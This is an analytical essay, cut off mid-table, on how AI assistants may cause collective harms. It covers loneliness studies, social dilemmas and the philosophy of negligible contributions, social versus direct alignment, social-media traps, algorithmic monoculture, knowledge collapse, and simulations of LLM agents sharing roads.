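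Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the break ended, when people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. The fourteen-day group also reported more contact with others in person (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). Time spent working, mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly.

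Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead of using AI. But only 7.7% of the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

Random assignment makes it likely that the break itself caused the drop in loneliness, but dropout makes this less certain. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. If the people who left were becoming more or less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison between the groups is biased. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. By the final survey, only about 70% of the original participants remained.

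Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so those who had just given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected and answered accordingly. Of the people in the fourteen-day group who finished, 19% had broken the rules at least once, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than that of a complete break.

The later result is particularly hard to interpret. The fourteen-day group reported still using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. The lower loneliness might reflect continued lower use of AI, renewed friendships, or a difference in who answered the final survey.

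The design also can't show why ordinary use might make people lonelier, because it removed the whole assistant, including its knowledge, speed and manner. An assistant that had never learned from anyone's approval might displace just as many conversations, since its recipes, for example, could be just as good. The experiment doesn't show how lonely these people would have been if they had never started using AI, or what a year without it would do. They all used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week, so they may not resemble people who depend on it more heavily.

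### When a chatbot is the company

Some people use chatbots because they are lonely, and the short-term results for them are encouraging. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, reports experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot left people less lonely, including one study that followed participants for a week. Denton and colleagues also cite a study in which social chatbots eased loneliness and social anxiety, although participants were not randomly assigned. An assistant's attention can therefore benefit people, and a developer who suppressed every comforting reply would remove that benefit.

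These findings don't contradict the ChatGPT experiment. Talking to a chatbot may be better than spending the evening alone but worse than calling a friend. It probably replaces time alone for some people and calls to friends for others, and a one-week study can't show whether someone gradually stops calling friends.

The longer-term evidence on companions is mostly correlational. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes Stanford research on more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service where people design chatbots and talk to them. Among people with small social networks, those who used the chatbots intensely tended to have lower well-being. The chatbots may have made them feel worse, or people who already felt bad may have used them more. Both could be true if lonely people turn to chatbots and then have less time to meet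 anyone. To find out, researchers could give companions to a random half of a group of isolated people for several months, then count how many friends and relatives each person in the group still sees.

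## Small choices repeated across millions of users

If one lonely man talks to a chatbot instead of phoning a friend, it hardly affects anyone else, but if millions of people do it, friends may phone one another less in general, even though nobody wanted that. The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn described this kind of outcome in his 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*.

Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather. In good weather, many people drove, flew or took the bus. The railway earned too little to keep the line open and closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers (Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016).

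Each traveler decided how to make a single trip, not whether Ithaca should have a railway, and could reasonably assume that the train would still be running next time. The railway company had to decide whether to keep the line, but its main evidence of what people wanted was ticket sales. Ticket sales don't measure how much someone who drives all summer values being able to take the train in a snowstorm.

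Suppose the railway line costs $20,000 a year to run, and 1,000 residents would each pay up to $40 a year to keep it. They could cover the cost by paying $20 each, and all be better off. But if each takes only two $5 trips a year, the line earns $10,000, half of what it costs to run, and closes.

Kahn proposed asking how much people would have pledged to spend each year on prepaid tickets to keep the service. He thought the pledges would have exceeded what people actually spent, but he based this on introspection, so it isn't certain that closing the line was a mistake. He also claimed only that small choices don't necessarily add up to what people would vote for. Often they do, as when customers abandon a product for a better one.

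An AI system that learns from people's choices has the same problem as the railway. A programmer who asks an assistant for help instead of posting on a public forum wants a quick answer. The forum may close if enough people do the same, though she isn't choosing to close it. More data on such choices would not show how many of these people wanted to keep the forum.

### A cost too small to notice

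Suppose a choice gives the person who makes it 1 unit of welfare but takes 0.0000002 units from each of 10 million people, including that person. The total loss is 2 units, twice the benefit, but no individual could detect their share of it. The table shows how welfare changes as more of the 10 million make the choice.

| People who make the choice | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others | Total |
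|---|---|---|---|
| One | +0.9999998 | −0.0000002 | −1 |
| Half | 0 | −1 | −5 million |
| All | −1 | (nobody left) | −10 million |

Each person gains almost a full unit by making the choice, whatever the others do, but if everyone makes it, everyone ends up 1 unit worse off. The hundred households that share a transformer face the same kind of social dilemma, but their 5-cent costs show up on a bill, whereas here no single person's choice does anyone noticeable harm.

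### Can a negligible contribution be wrong?

Derek Parfit invented a story to test this excuse. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times until the victim is in severe pain. In the New Statesman's retelling, each torturer then switches to pressing a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Most people think these "harmless torturers" act as badly as they did before.

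Explaining why is harder. One explanation is that imperceptible harms are still harms, and a thousand of them add up. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds this plausible for some harms but not for pain. If a victim feels exactly the same with 778 switches on as with 777, it is hard to see how the 778th added to his pain.

Parfit also suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should count as part of that set. One answer, from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, is that people share responsibility for a joint project when they intend to do their part in it. This may fit the torturers, but Kutz acknowledges that many harms involve no joint project. Drivers don't set out to warm the climate together, and people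 who use the same app usually have no common aim.

Kagan's own answer relies on probability. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. A customer who buys one chicken will probably not affect the order, but her purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens to it, so on average she adds one. More generally, if *n* similar acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, each act has an expected value of (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative whenever the harm exceeds the good.

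The same reasoning applies to the 10 million people. Suppose the harm comes in steps, so that everyone loses 0.01 units at once after every 50,000 choices. Each choice then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a total loss of 100,000 units. The expected harm per choice is 2 units, the same as when the harm was spread evenly.

Kagan argues that even in the torture case, at least one turn of the switch must make a difference to how the victim feels. If someone asks him at each setting whether he is in pain, he says no at the lowest and yes at the highest, so his answer has to change somewhere in between.

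In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky argued that some harms may have no precise tipping point. Kagan had described a village that overfishes a lake until the fish can no longer replace themselves. There may be no exact number of fish at which this happens, only a gradual change from a healthy population to a failing one. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), Nefsky maintains that some acts have no chance of making a difference. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* proposes that people still have a reason to avoid such acts if the acts make the harm more secure, meaning roughly harder to prevent.

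Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts for the sake of argument that harms come in steps but disputes how likely one person is to trigger a step. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. One more customer has almost no chance of taking sales past 18,000, so her expected effect on printing is close to zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains usually contain similar buffers, such as meat that goes out of date on the shelf. Similarly, if one household turns off its lights, the change is too small for the power company to notice.

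The disagreement depends partly on what a person knows. She has reason to use Kagan's average if she has no idea how close the next step is, but not if she knows there is a large buffer. Kagan accepts that if a customer somehow knew her purchase would change nothing, its results would give no reason to object to it.

Nefsky suggests a way to hold people responsible without claiming that each act makes a difference. She argues that a vote can help a candidate win even if the result would have been the same without it. Because people help in this way, she thinks their duty is to do their part often enough, not on every occasion. So someone can drive for pleasure one Sunday without doing wrong, as long as they drive less over the year. An assistant that evaluated each request separately could approve every one of that person's drives without detecting that together they broke this duty.

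### From one user to the rule for all of them

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, but their debate suggests an argument about it:

1. An AI system applies one decision rule, a general disposition to answer in a certain way, to all requests of the same kind.
2. Whoever sets that rule brings about the sum of its effects.
3. The sum is not negligible, even if the effect of each answer is.
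4. So the developer can't excuse the rule by saying that each answer makes almost no difference.

In the example, a rule that grants the request produces 10 million units of benefit and 20 million units of harm. A system with direct alignment, which pursues its user's goals regardless of the effect on others, would grant the request every time.

People have long used "What if everyone did that?" as a moral test. Kagan rejects the test as an answer to his problem because it can condemn an act that has no bad results. But for a developer the question is practical, because the rule it sets gives everyone who makes the same request the same answer. The total effect is then a consequence of the developer's own act, so someone who cares only about the results of individual acts can accept the argument when it is applied to a developer.

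The developer's position also avoids much of the dispute about buffers. Suppose an assistant starts buying one of Richard's shirts every month for each of 5,000 users who would not otherwise have bought one. His sales rise to between 19,000 and 21,000, and he prints 5,000 more shirts. If the assistant buys for only 1,000 users, sales reach at most 17,000 and printing doesn't change. So a rule applied to many users has a large effect only if their number is large compared with the buffer.

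Scale does not necessarily change whether the harm exceeds the benefit. Each choice in the table does 2 units of harm and provides 1 unit of benefit, whether a hundred people make it or 10 million. As more people make the choice, the total at stake grows, so there is more reason to find out what it is. The balance can change when there are thresholds, such as when a transformer can handle ten cars charging at once but not thirty.

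### Objections to the argument from scale

Users are often responsible for harm that results from their requests, but that doesn't excuse the developer. Two people can both be responsible for the same harm, as when one sells a weapon and the other uses it. A user is more responsible if she knows about the harm and decides to go ahead, and less so if the agent chose the harmful method itself. In the German simulation, for example, households asked for low bills, and the scheduling programs chose a method that overloaded a transformer.

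A user may still have a right to decide for herself, even when the combined effect of many such decisions is bad. That right would be a reason for the developer to grant the request, separate from the claim that each answer is harmless.

A developer may also say that a competitor would grant any request the developer refused. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) supports this excuse in an extreme case. If everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever one person does, holding back achieves nothing, and the fault lies with the others. Adding up a system's effects would then overstate the difference the developer makes.

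In an example from Kagan, five people together save 25 lives, although four of them could have done it without the fifth. The fifth person should have gone to save someone else, who died without his help. Giving each rescuer credit for five lives makes it seem that he did better by staying. A developer would make a similar mistake if it counted all the harm from its system as harm it could prevent.

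The excuse is stronger the more users would switch. Suppose the developer refuses the request, and 95% of its 10 million users get the service elsewhere. Each of the other 500,000 gives up 1 unit and spares people 2 units, for a total net gain of 500,000. If switching takes 0.1 units of effort, the 9.5 million who switch lose a total of 950,000, so the refusal makes things worse. If only half switch, the net gain is 5 million and the effort costs 500,000, so refusing is better. In this example, refusing is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 91% of users switch.

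Few companies know this number in advance, and each has a commercial reason to guess high. If every company gives the same excuse, they are in much the same position as the original 10 million users. But a few large companies can watch and copy one another far more easily than millions of strangers can, and a regulator can set rules for all of them at once. If one company changes what it does, the others are therefore less likely to carry on as before.

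Another objection is that users differ, so no single rule suits them all. Suppose 3 million of the 10 million users gain 5 units from the choice, perhaps because of a disability, while the rest still gain 1. Granting every request now produces 22 million units of benefit and 20 million of harm, so it is better than refusing everyone. Granting only the requests of the 3 million is better still, because it produces 15 million units of benefit and 6 million of harm.

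This counts against crude rules and shows that the sum can favor granting requests, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a decision rule can treat different users differently. The system then has to identify the people who gain most. If it asks users, everyone has a reason to claim to be one of them. Even if it identifies them perfectly, the other 7 million each lose 0.6 units and get nothing in return. They are better off than they would be if everyone made the choice, but they may reasonably consider the rule unfair.

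Finally, it would be unreasonable to blame a developer for a combined effect that nobody could have predicted. But a developer can run simulations before release, as Hein and colleagues did for the transformer, and can look for harm afterwards. If it learns of the harm and keeps the rule anyway, it no longer has this excuse.

However, the usual way of testing a new feature can hide such harm. Suppose a company gives the feature to a random half of the 10 million people, and everyone who gets it uses it. As the middle row of the table shows, those with the feature end up at 0 and those without it at −1. Because the harm falls equally on both groups, the company finds that the feature makes people 1 unit better off, just as it would if the feature did no harm at all.

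If the harm stays local, as strain on a transformer does, the company could compare whole towns with and without the feature. If the harm spreads to everyone, the company would need other evidence, such as measurements of the harm before and after release. Harm that adds up across users may be foreseeable even when standard tests don't detect it.

### Small benefits add up too

Parfit also devised a case about small benefits. In Nefsky's version, ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men in the desert are in pain from thirst. Any water people donate goes into a cart and is shared equally among the men. One pint gives each man about a drop, which he won't notice, but if most people contribute, the men get relief.

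An AI system can combine many such small contributions. Suppose each user who keeps a default setting loses 1 unit of welfare but creates 2 units, spread across all 10 million users. If everyone keeps it, each user ends up 1 unit better off, but no user has a selfish reason to choose it alone. The developer can bring about the whole benefit with one decision, though each user still bears a loss they might not have accepted if asked.

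The small harms of restricting users also add up. If a developer adds an unnecessary warning that takes three seconds to read, and 10 million people see it once a day, together they lose more than 8,000 hours a day. A developer that counts the small harms of granting requests also has to count those of refusing or delaying them.

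## Good for each user, worse for everyone

A developer can judge its AI system only by whether each user got what she wanted, or by the sum of the system's effects on everyone. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls the first standard direct alignment, in which the system pursues its operator's goals, and the second social alignment, in which it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects.

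In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out race so that it won't discriminate. The program picks up race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization but doesn't change it. The recommender does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

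Korinek and Balwit also describe a version in which Mark is dismayed by the polarization. They treat that as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The public suffers the same harm in both versions, but Mark has a personal reason to fix it only in this one.

"Operator" here means whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and these may be different parties. With a chatbot, usually a company trains and runs the system while the user decides what it does, so the company may have goals that conflict with the user's. But even if every user had a perfectly loyal system, the systems could still harm other people.

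Social alignment requires someone to weigh the gains and losses of everyone affected, which takes a rule for combining them. It doesn't require a system to avoid every externality. Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a lot of value but displaces some jobs may well be worth having. Some externalities are good, such as the public benefits of a tool that speeds up scientific discovery.

### Rules for combining welfare

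Korinek and Balwit's benchmark, "ideal social alignment," is what we would get if society had a complete ranking of all outcomes and operated the AI system itself. A social welfare function can represent such a ranking by giving each outcome a single score, usually based on how well off each person is. The system would pick the outcome with the highest score. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare. A Rawlsian (or "maximin") function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off person.

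These functions can rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara live in a building with one heating system, and an AI system sets the temperature. Cara can barely afford her share of the bill.

| Temperature | Ana | Ben | Cara | Sum | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 20 °C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 |

A system that maximizes the sum picks 22 °C, and one that protects the worst-off person picks 20 °C. Both rules assume that a point of welfare is worth the same to each person. If each of Cara's points were worth three of anyone else's, the first system would also pick 20 °C, by 22 to 20.

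Society doesn't always have a consistent ranking of options, even when each person does. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority preferences can go in a circle. If Ana ranks three temperatures 22, 20, 18 from best to worst, Ben ranks them 20, 18, 22, and Cara ranks them 18, 22, 20, then majorities prefer 22 to 20, 20 to 18, and 18 to 22. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result.

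Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, which covers only the choices on which nearly everyone agrees. If 24 °C would give the three residents 8, 7 and 0 points, all of them would prefer 22 °C, so a socially aligned system wouldn't pick 24 °C. The partial ranking doesn't cover the choice between 22 °C and 20 °C. People may agree to let the operator make such choices, or they may need politics to resolve the conflict. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfectly altruistic operator becomes a dictator if he acts on a mistaken idea of what society wants.

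In a social dilemma, though, a partial ranking of outcomes is enough, because restraint by everyone raises total welfare, leaves the worst-off person better off, and would win a unanimous vote.

### How better assistants can create a dilemma

An AI system with perfect direct alignment gives its user whatever advantage it can. In a social dilemma, this can leave everyone worse off, because each side becomes better at doing what harms the other.

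Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for a job worth 10 points to either of them. With ordinary applications, each has a 50% chance, worth 5 points. An AI agent can prepare an elaborate portfolio, but the applicant loses 2 points in fees and time. If the agent does this badly, the portfolio raises the applicant's chance by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 point, so neither applicant uses an agent and both stay at 5.

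Now suppose the agents improve, so that a portfolio raises its owner's chance by 40 percentage points. If only Ana has one, she gets 9 − 2 = 7 points and Ben gets 1. If both have one, their chances are equal again and each gets 5 − 2 = 3. Each does better with a portfolio whatever the other does, so both get one and end up with 3 points instead of the 5 they would have without portfolios. Both agents work correctly and follow instructions, and the loss comes entirely from their having become more useful to their own users.

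This would not be a loss overall if the portfolios helped the employer choose the better candidate. Korinek and Balwit make a similar point about two companies whose AI systems compete for customers. Each company's gain is the other's loss, but society allows this because competition can benefit consumers.

Better direct alignment can also help people escape a dilemma. If Ana cares about Ben, an agent that serves her goals well will take him into account. The two agents might also agree not to prepare portfolios, provided each could check that the other had complied. Both applicants would then return to 5 points.

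### Leaving TikTok alone or together

The job example is theoretical. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied social media and tried to measure whether people use a product that they would prefer nobody had. They call this a product market trap.

Economists usually measure a person's consumer surplus from a free product by asking how much money she would accept to give it up. But this method assumes that everyone else keeps the product. If TikTok's popularity makes life worse for people who aren't on it, a student may demand a large payment to leave because she would dislike being left out, even if TikTok does her no good.

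In 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students three versions of this question. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while others kept theirs. They then asked how much students would need if all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked whether all participating students, including the respondent, should deactivate together. Students could ask for a payment or offer to give up money to make this happen.

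The researchers told students that a computer would draw an amount at random, and that a student selected to take part would receive that amount if it was above the lowest payment she had said she would accept. A student who overstated this minimum therefore risked missing an offer she would have liked to take.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
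| Average payment needed to leave once the others had been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment needed for all to leave together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who wanted all to leave even without payment | 60% | 46% |

The negative amounts mean that the average user would have paid for everyone to leave. Non-users would have paid even more, an average of $65 to remove TikTok and $39 to remove Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

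The usual measure is positive and the corrected one negative because they compare using the app with different alternatives. If life on a campus without TikTok counts as $0, the average user is at −$24 when everyone uses it. She would need $55 to quit while others stay, so being left out must be worth about −$79 to her. She uses the app because being left out is worse. For Instagram, the same calculation gives −$6 for using it and −$53 for being left out.

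A person can be in this trap without lacking self-control. A daily time limit may help someone who watches more than she planned, but not someone who stays on an app because her friends are there. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it, and 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, so the same app can involve both the trap and a problem of self-control.

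Users also disagreed more than the averages show. The median Instagram user would have needed about $10 to accept a joint deactivation. More than half of Instagram's users placed a positive value on its existence, so removing it would have harmed them.

### How far to trust the valuations

The researchers told students that they would carry out the joint deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never recruited that many, so no campus deactivated. They acknowledge that this offer came close to deceiving participants. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of success at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly. But each student knew that her own answer was very unlikely to decide the outcome, so she risked almost nothing by saying that she would pay to get the whole campus off TikTok.

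The result also depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, while 60% wanted a joint deactivation without payment. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it and 46% wanted the deactivation. The answers need not match, because a four-week break from a platform, shared with friends on the same campus, isn't the same as a world without it. Still, none of these percentages should be treated as precise.

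Another possible problem is that students could express a strong dislike only in the joint question, since leaving alone is free and nobody would sensibly pay to do it. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues assigned the lowest possible value, −$210, to everyone who had asked for no payment to leave alone. The averages for leaving alone were still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, so the difference in scales doesn't explain the change of sign.

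Students' answers might also reflect a dislike of big technology companies or of other people's phone habits. The researchers therefore ran the same experiment with map apps, which people can give up without feeling much left out. The value of maps also fell in the joint question, so some general dislike probably plays a part. But the value of maps stayed clearly positive and fell by less than Instagram's.

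The sample may not represent users in general. The participants were on average 21 years old and mostly women, and they answered during the summer break, when it may be harder to meet friends in person. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the volunteers seem to have been more critical of the platform. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), says that older adults may be less afraid of missing out. It also discloses that some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks from social media.

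The experiment didn't change anyone's feed, so it can't show how much recommendation algorithms contribute to the trap. It does show why an operator might want to make such a trap worse, since a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, as well as by improving the product. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without an account, according to the brief.

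AI assistants could create a similar trap at work. Denton and colleagues suggest that as AI lets people produce more, employers may come to expect more and faster work, until employees can't do without AI. Some workers might then pay to keep their assistant while wishing that nobody had one. Researchers could test this by asking employees at one company what payment, if any, they would want for giving up AI on their own, and what they would want if all their coworkers gave it up too.

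### When firms share a more accurate algorithm

In these traps, people's choices harm others. Decisions can also get worse because people make the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study firms that all use one algorithm to rank job applicants. It was already clear that these firms would fail together if the algorithm had an unexpected flaw. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the firms can also hire worse applicants on average when nothing unusual happens, even though the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgment.

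A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each want to hire one person, and they choose in random order. One candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A firm's own reviewers rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time and last otherwise. The two firms' reviewers make mistakes independently of each other, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

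| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own reviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewers | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring the outstanding candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each firm's chance is 40%, compared with 42% when neither does. This is because a second opinion can correct the first only if it is independent. Separate reviewers both misjudge the candidate 16% of the time, whereas the shared algorithm causes both firms to overlook her 20% of the time.

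The harm comes from both firms using the same algorithm. If one firm uses it and the other keeps its reviewers, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 92% of the time, which is the best result. If the algorithm were right more than 84% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it than using their own reviewers. If it were right less than 75% of the time, a firm whose competitor used it would do better with its own reviewers. Only between 75% and 84% does each firm gain by using the algorithm while both end up worse off.

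Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers much more general rankings, but it needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when the competitor that picked before it is less accurate. One standard model of ranking errors always meets these conditions, but in another, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

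The losses in the paper's numerical examples are small. With three firms, each gets 0.551 units of value with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case, the shared algorithm lowers the total by about 4%. The paper also includes examples in which a positive total becomes negative, so there is no general limit on the loss in its model.

These results are theoretical, and so are the main replies. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but does not settle whether the same holds in other models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if firms are free to decide whether to adopt the shared tool, the loss can only be modest. It adds that a shared tool can be at least as accurate as separate judgments. For example, the tool could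 average the estimates the firms would have made on their own, which would preserve the information that is lost when they share an ordinary algorithm.

This last point matters for AI assistants because the number of systems can differ from the number of independent sources of information. A single assistant that draws on many independent judgments may advise people better than a hundred assistants trained on the same data. Measurements suggest that separate systems are often alike. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues found that independently deployed models gave the same people the same decisions. An applicant rejected by one firm's model may then be rejected everywhere, which harms her even if the average quality of hiring doesn't change.

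### Personal advice and common knowledge

People who rely on AI advice may also stop producing the knowledge that everyone's decisions depend on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this possibility mathematically.

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how stocks and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. Each kind of knowledge makes the other more useful. People acquire both through the same effort, and some of what they learn adds to the community's general knowledge, which mostly benefits others. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare bug to fix her own system. If she posts the solution on a public forum, it mostly helps other people.

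An AI agent that gives a person good advice about her own situation takes away much of her reason to learn for herself. She is better off, since otherwise she would not rely on it. But the community loses what she would have added to general knowledge, which goes out of date and shrinks if people don't renew it.

A much simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows how the decline can lead to further decline. A community has 100 units of general knowledge. A tenth goes out of date each year, and the members replace it by adding 10 units as long as they keep learning. Someone who has fully worked out her own situation gains a tenth of the stock from her decisions, or 10 points, minus 4 points for the effort of learning. If an AI system does part of this work for her, she gets that part of the benefit without the effort, and she learns only if the rest is worth more than 4 points.

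| Part of the work the AI system does | General knowledge needed for people to keep learning |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Half | 80 |
| 70% | 133 |

When the AI system does half the work, the community is safe at 100 units of knowledge, but a setback that took it below 80 would start a decline. Without AI, the threshold is 40. When the system does 70% of the work, people would need 133 units to keep learning, but they have only 100. They stop at once, and at first each of them gains, because they get 7 points without effort instead of 10 points minus 4 for the effort of learning. After two years, the stock of knowledge has fallen to 81 and the advice is worth only 5.7 points. After nine years, the stock is below 40, and people would not start learning again even if the AI system disappeared.

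In the full model, where people adjust their effort gradually, a moderately accurate AI system can leave them better off, but very accurate advice is likely to do more harm than good in the long run. General knowledge collapses completely if the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their learning sharply in response. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare and make collapse less likely. The Stone Center says that in professions with mandatory training, AI would reduce common knowledge without eliminating it.

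One remedy that follows from the model is to make AI advice less precise on purpose. The Stone Center describes a temporary ban on AI agents while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Under such a policy, people would have to accept worse advice today about their health or savings for a benefit that nobody has measured. Better public forums and open archives would not require people to accept worse advice.

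The collapse is a theoretical result. How likely it is depends heavily on how much people cut back their learning as advice improves, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this. It also notes that new technologies have long raised similar alarms, and questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this last objection in an extension of their model. If AI adds some general knowledge, but not enough to replace human learning fully, a collapse would leave some knowledge instead of none. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, and so no older people who could pass on what they know.

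Some evidence supports the first step of the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that links lower activity on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, to the use of generative AI. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* reports a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote fewer articles on topics that ChatGPT handles well. These studies measure activity, not knowledge. The loss of knowledge is small if the missing questions were mostly ones that the forum had already answered, but larger if they include the first reports of new bugs.

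AI can also add to what people know or make their effort more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that it has helped scientists design new proteins and helped customer service agents by giving them relevant background information.

How AI systems collect knowledge may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a separate theoretical paper, compares several specialized systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, with one global system. It finds that replacing the specialized systems with the global one makes people's learning worse in at least one respect.

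### Better stories, less variety

Variety can also shrink while each person's work improves. Doshi and Hauser tested this in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). They asked about 300 people to write a very short story. Some wrote without help, while others could get one idea, or up to five, from GPT-4. Other people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

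In a study by Doshi and Hauser, readers found stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But these stories were also more similar to one another than stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while the whole collection becomes less varied.

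Both effects are measured, unlike the collapse of knowledge. Whether the combination is a loss depends on what readers want, since someone who reads fifty of the stories may get bored even though each one is better. The experiment didn't measure how much people enjoyed a whole collection, so it doesn't show that readers were worse off overall. The writers also produced only a few sentences on a set topic, with ideas from a single model, and people who work on a novel for two years may use AI quite differently.

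Other studies have found similar convergence. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which essays written with ChatGPT were much more alike than the other essays. Denton and colleagues say evidence is mounting that AI draws people toward common ideas.

Training on ratings of single answers could make this worse. Suppose raters would give one story idea 8 points and a hundred others 7.5. An assistant that tries to please each user gives everyone the 8-point idea. If it divided the other hundred ideas among users instead, each user would get an idea rated half a point lower, but the ideas would be far more varied overall. Raters couldn't reward that variety, because someone who sees one idea can't tell how many other people have received it.

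Telling AI systems to be different may not be enough either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which players could earn more by choosing differently from one another. Human players did so, but the language models' choices stayed as similar as before.

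## Experiments with many AI agents sharing a resource

When AI agents all tend to make the same choice, they can crowd into one part of a shared resource and leave the rest idle. Agents can also exhaust a resource because their users want more of it than there is. Both failures may produce a queue, but they have different causes and remedies.

In a conflict of interest, each user gains by taking more, as in the social dilemma of the hundred households that share a transformer. Better agents don't solve this problem, so the users need a limit, a price or an agreement that someone can enforce. When agents fail because they are too similar, some users would be better off if their agents did something else. Telling these agents to be less selfish may not help, because they need some way to make different choices.

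One way to tell the two apart is to change one agent's choice and keep the others the same. If that agent's user would gain from the change, a conflict of interest can't explain the original choice.

### Fifty agents on two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a daily commute for 50 agents, each a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini. Every day for 60 days, each agent chose between two identical roads. A road's travel time in minutes was 20 + 80 × its share of the traffic, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. If a share *p* of the agents takes one road, the average travel time is 60 + 160(*p* − ½)² minutes, which rises to 100 when they all take the same road.

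Each agent had the rules, a record of its own last five trips, and an instruction to consider how others might react. The researchers varied only the daily traffic message.

| Daily message | Average travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | Nearly all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 min | About two-thirds switched every day |
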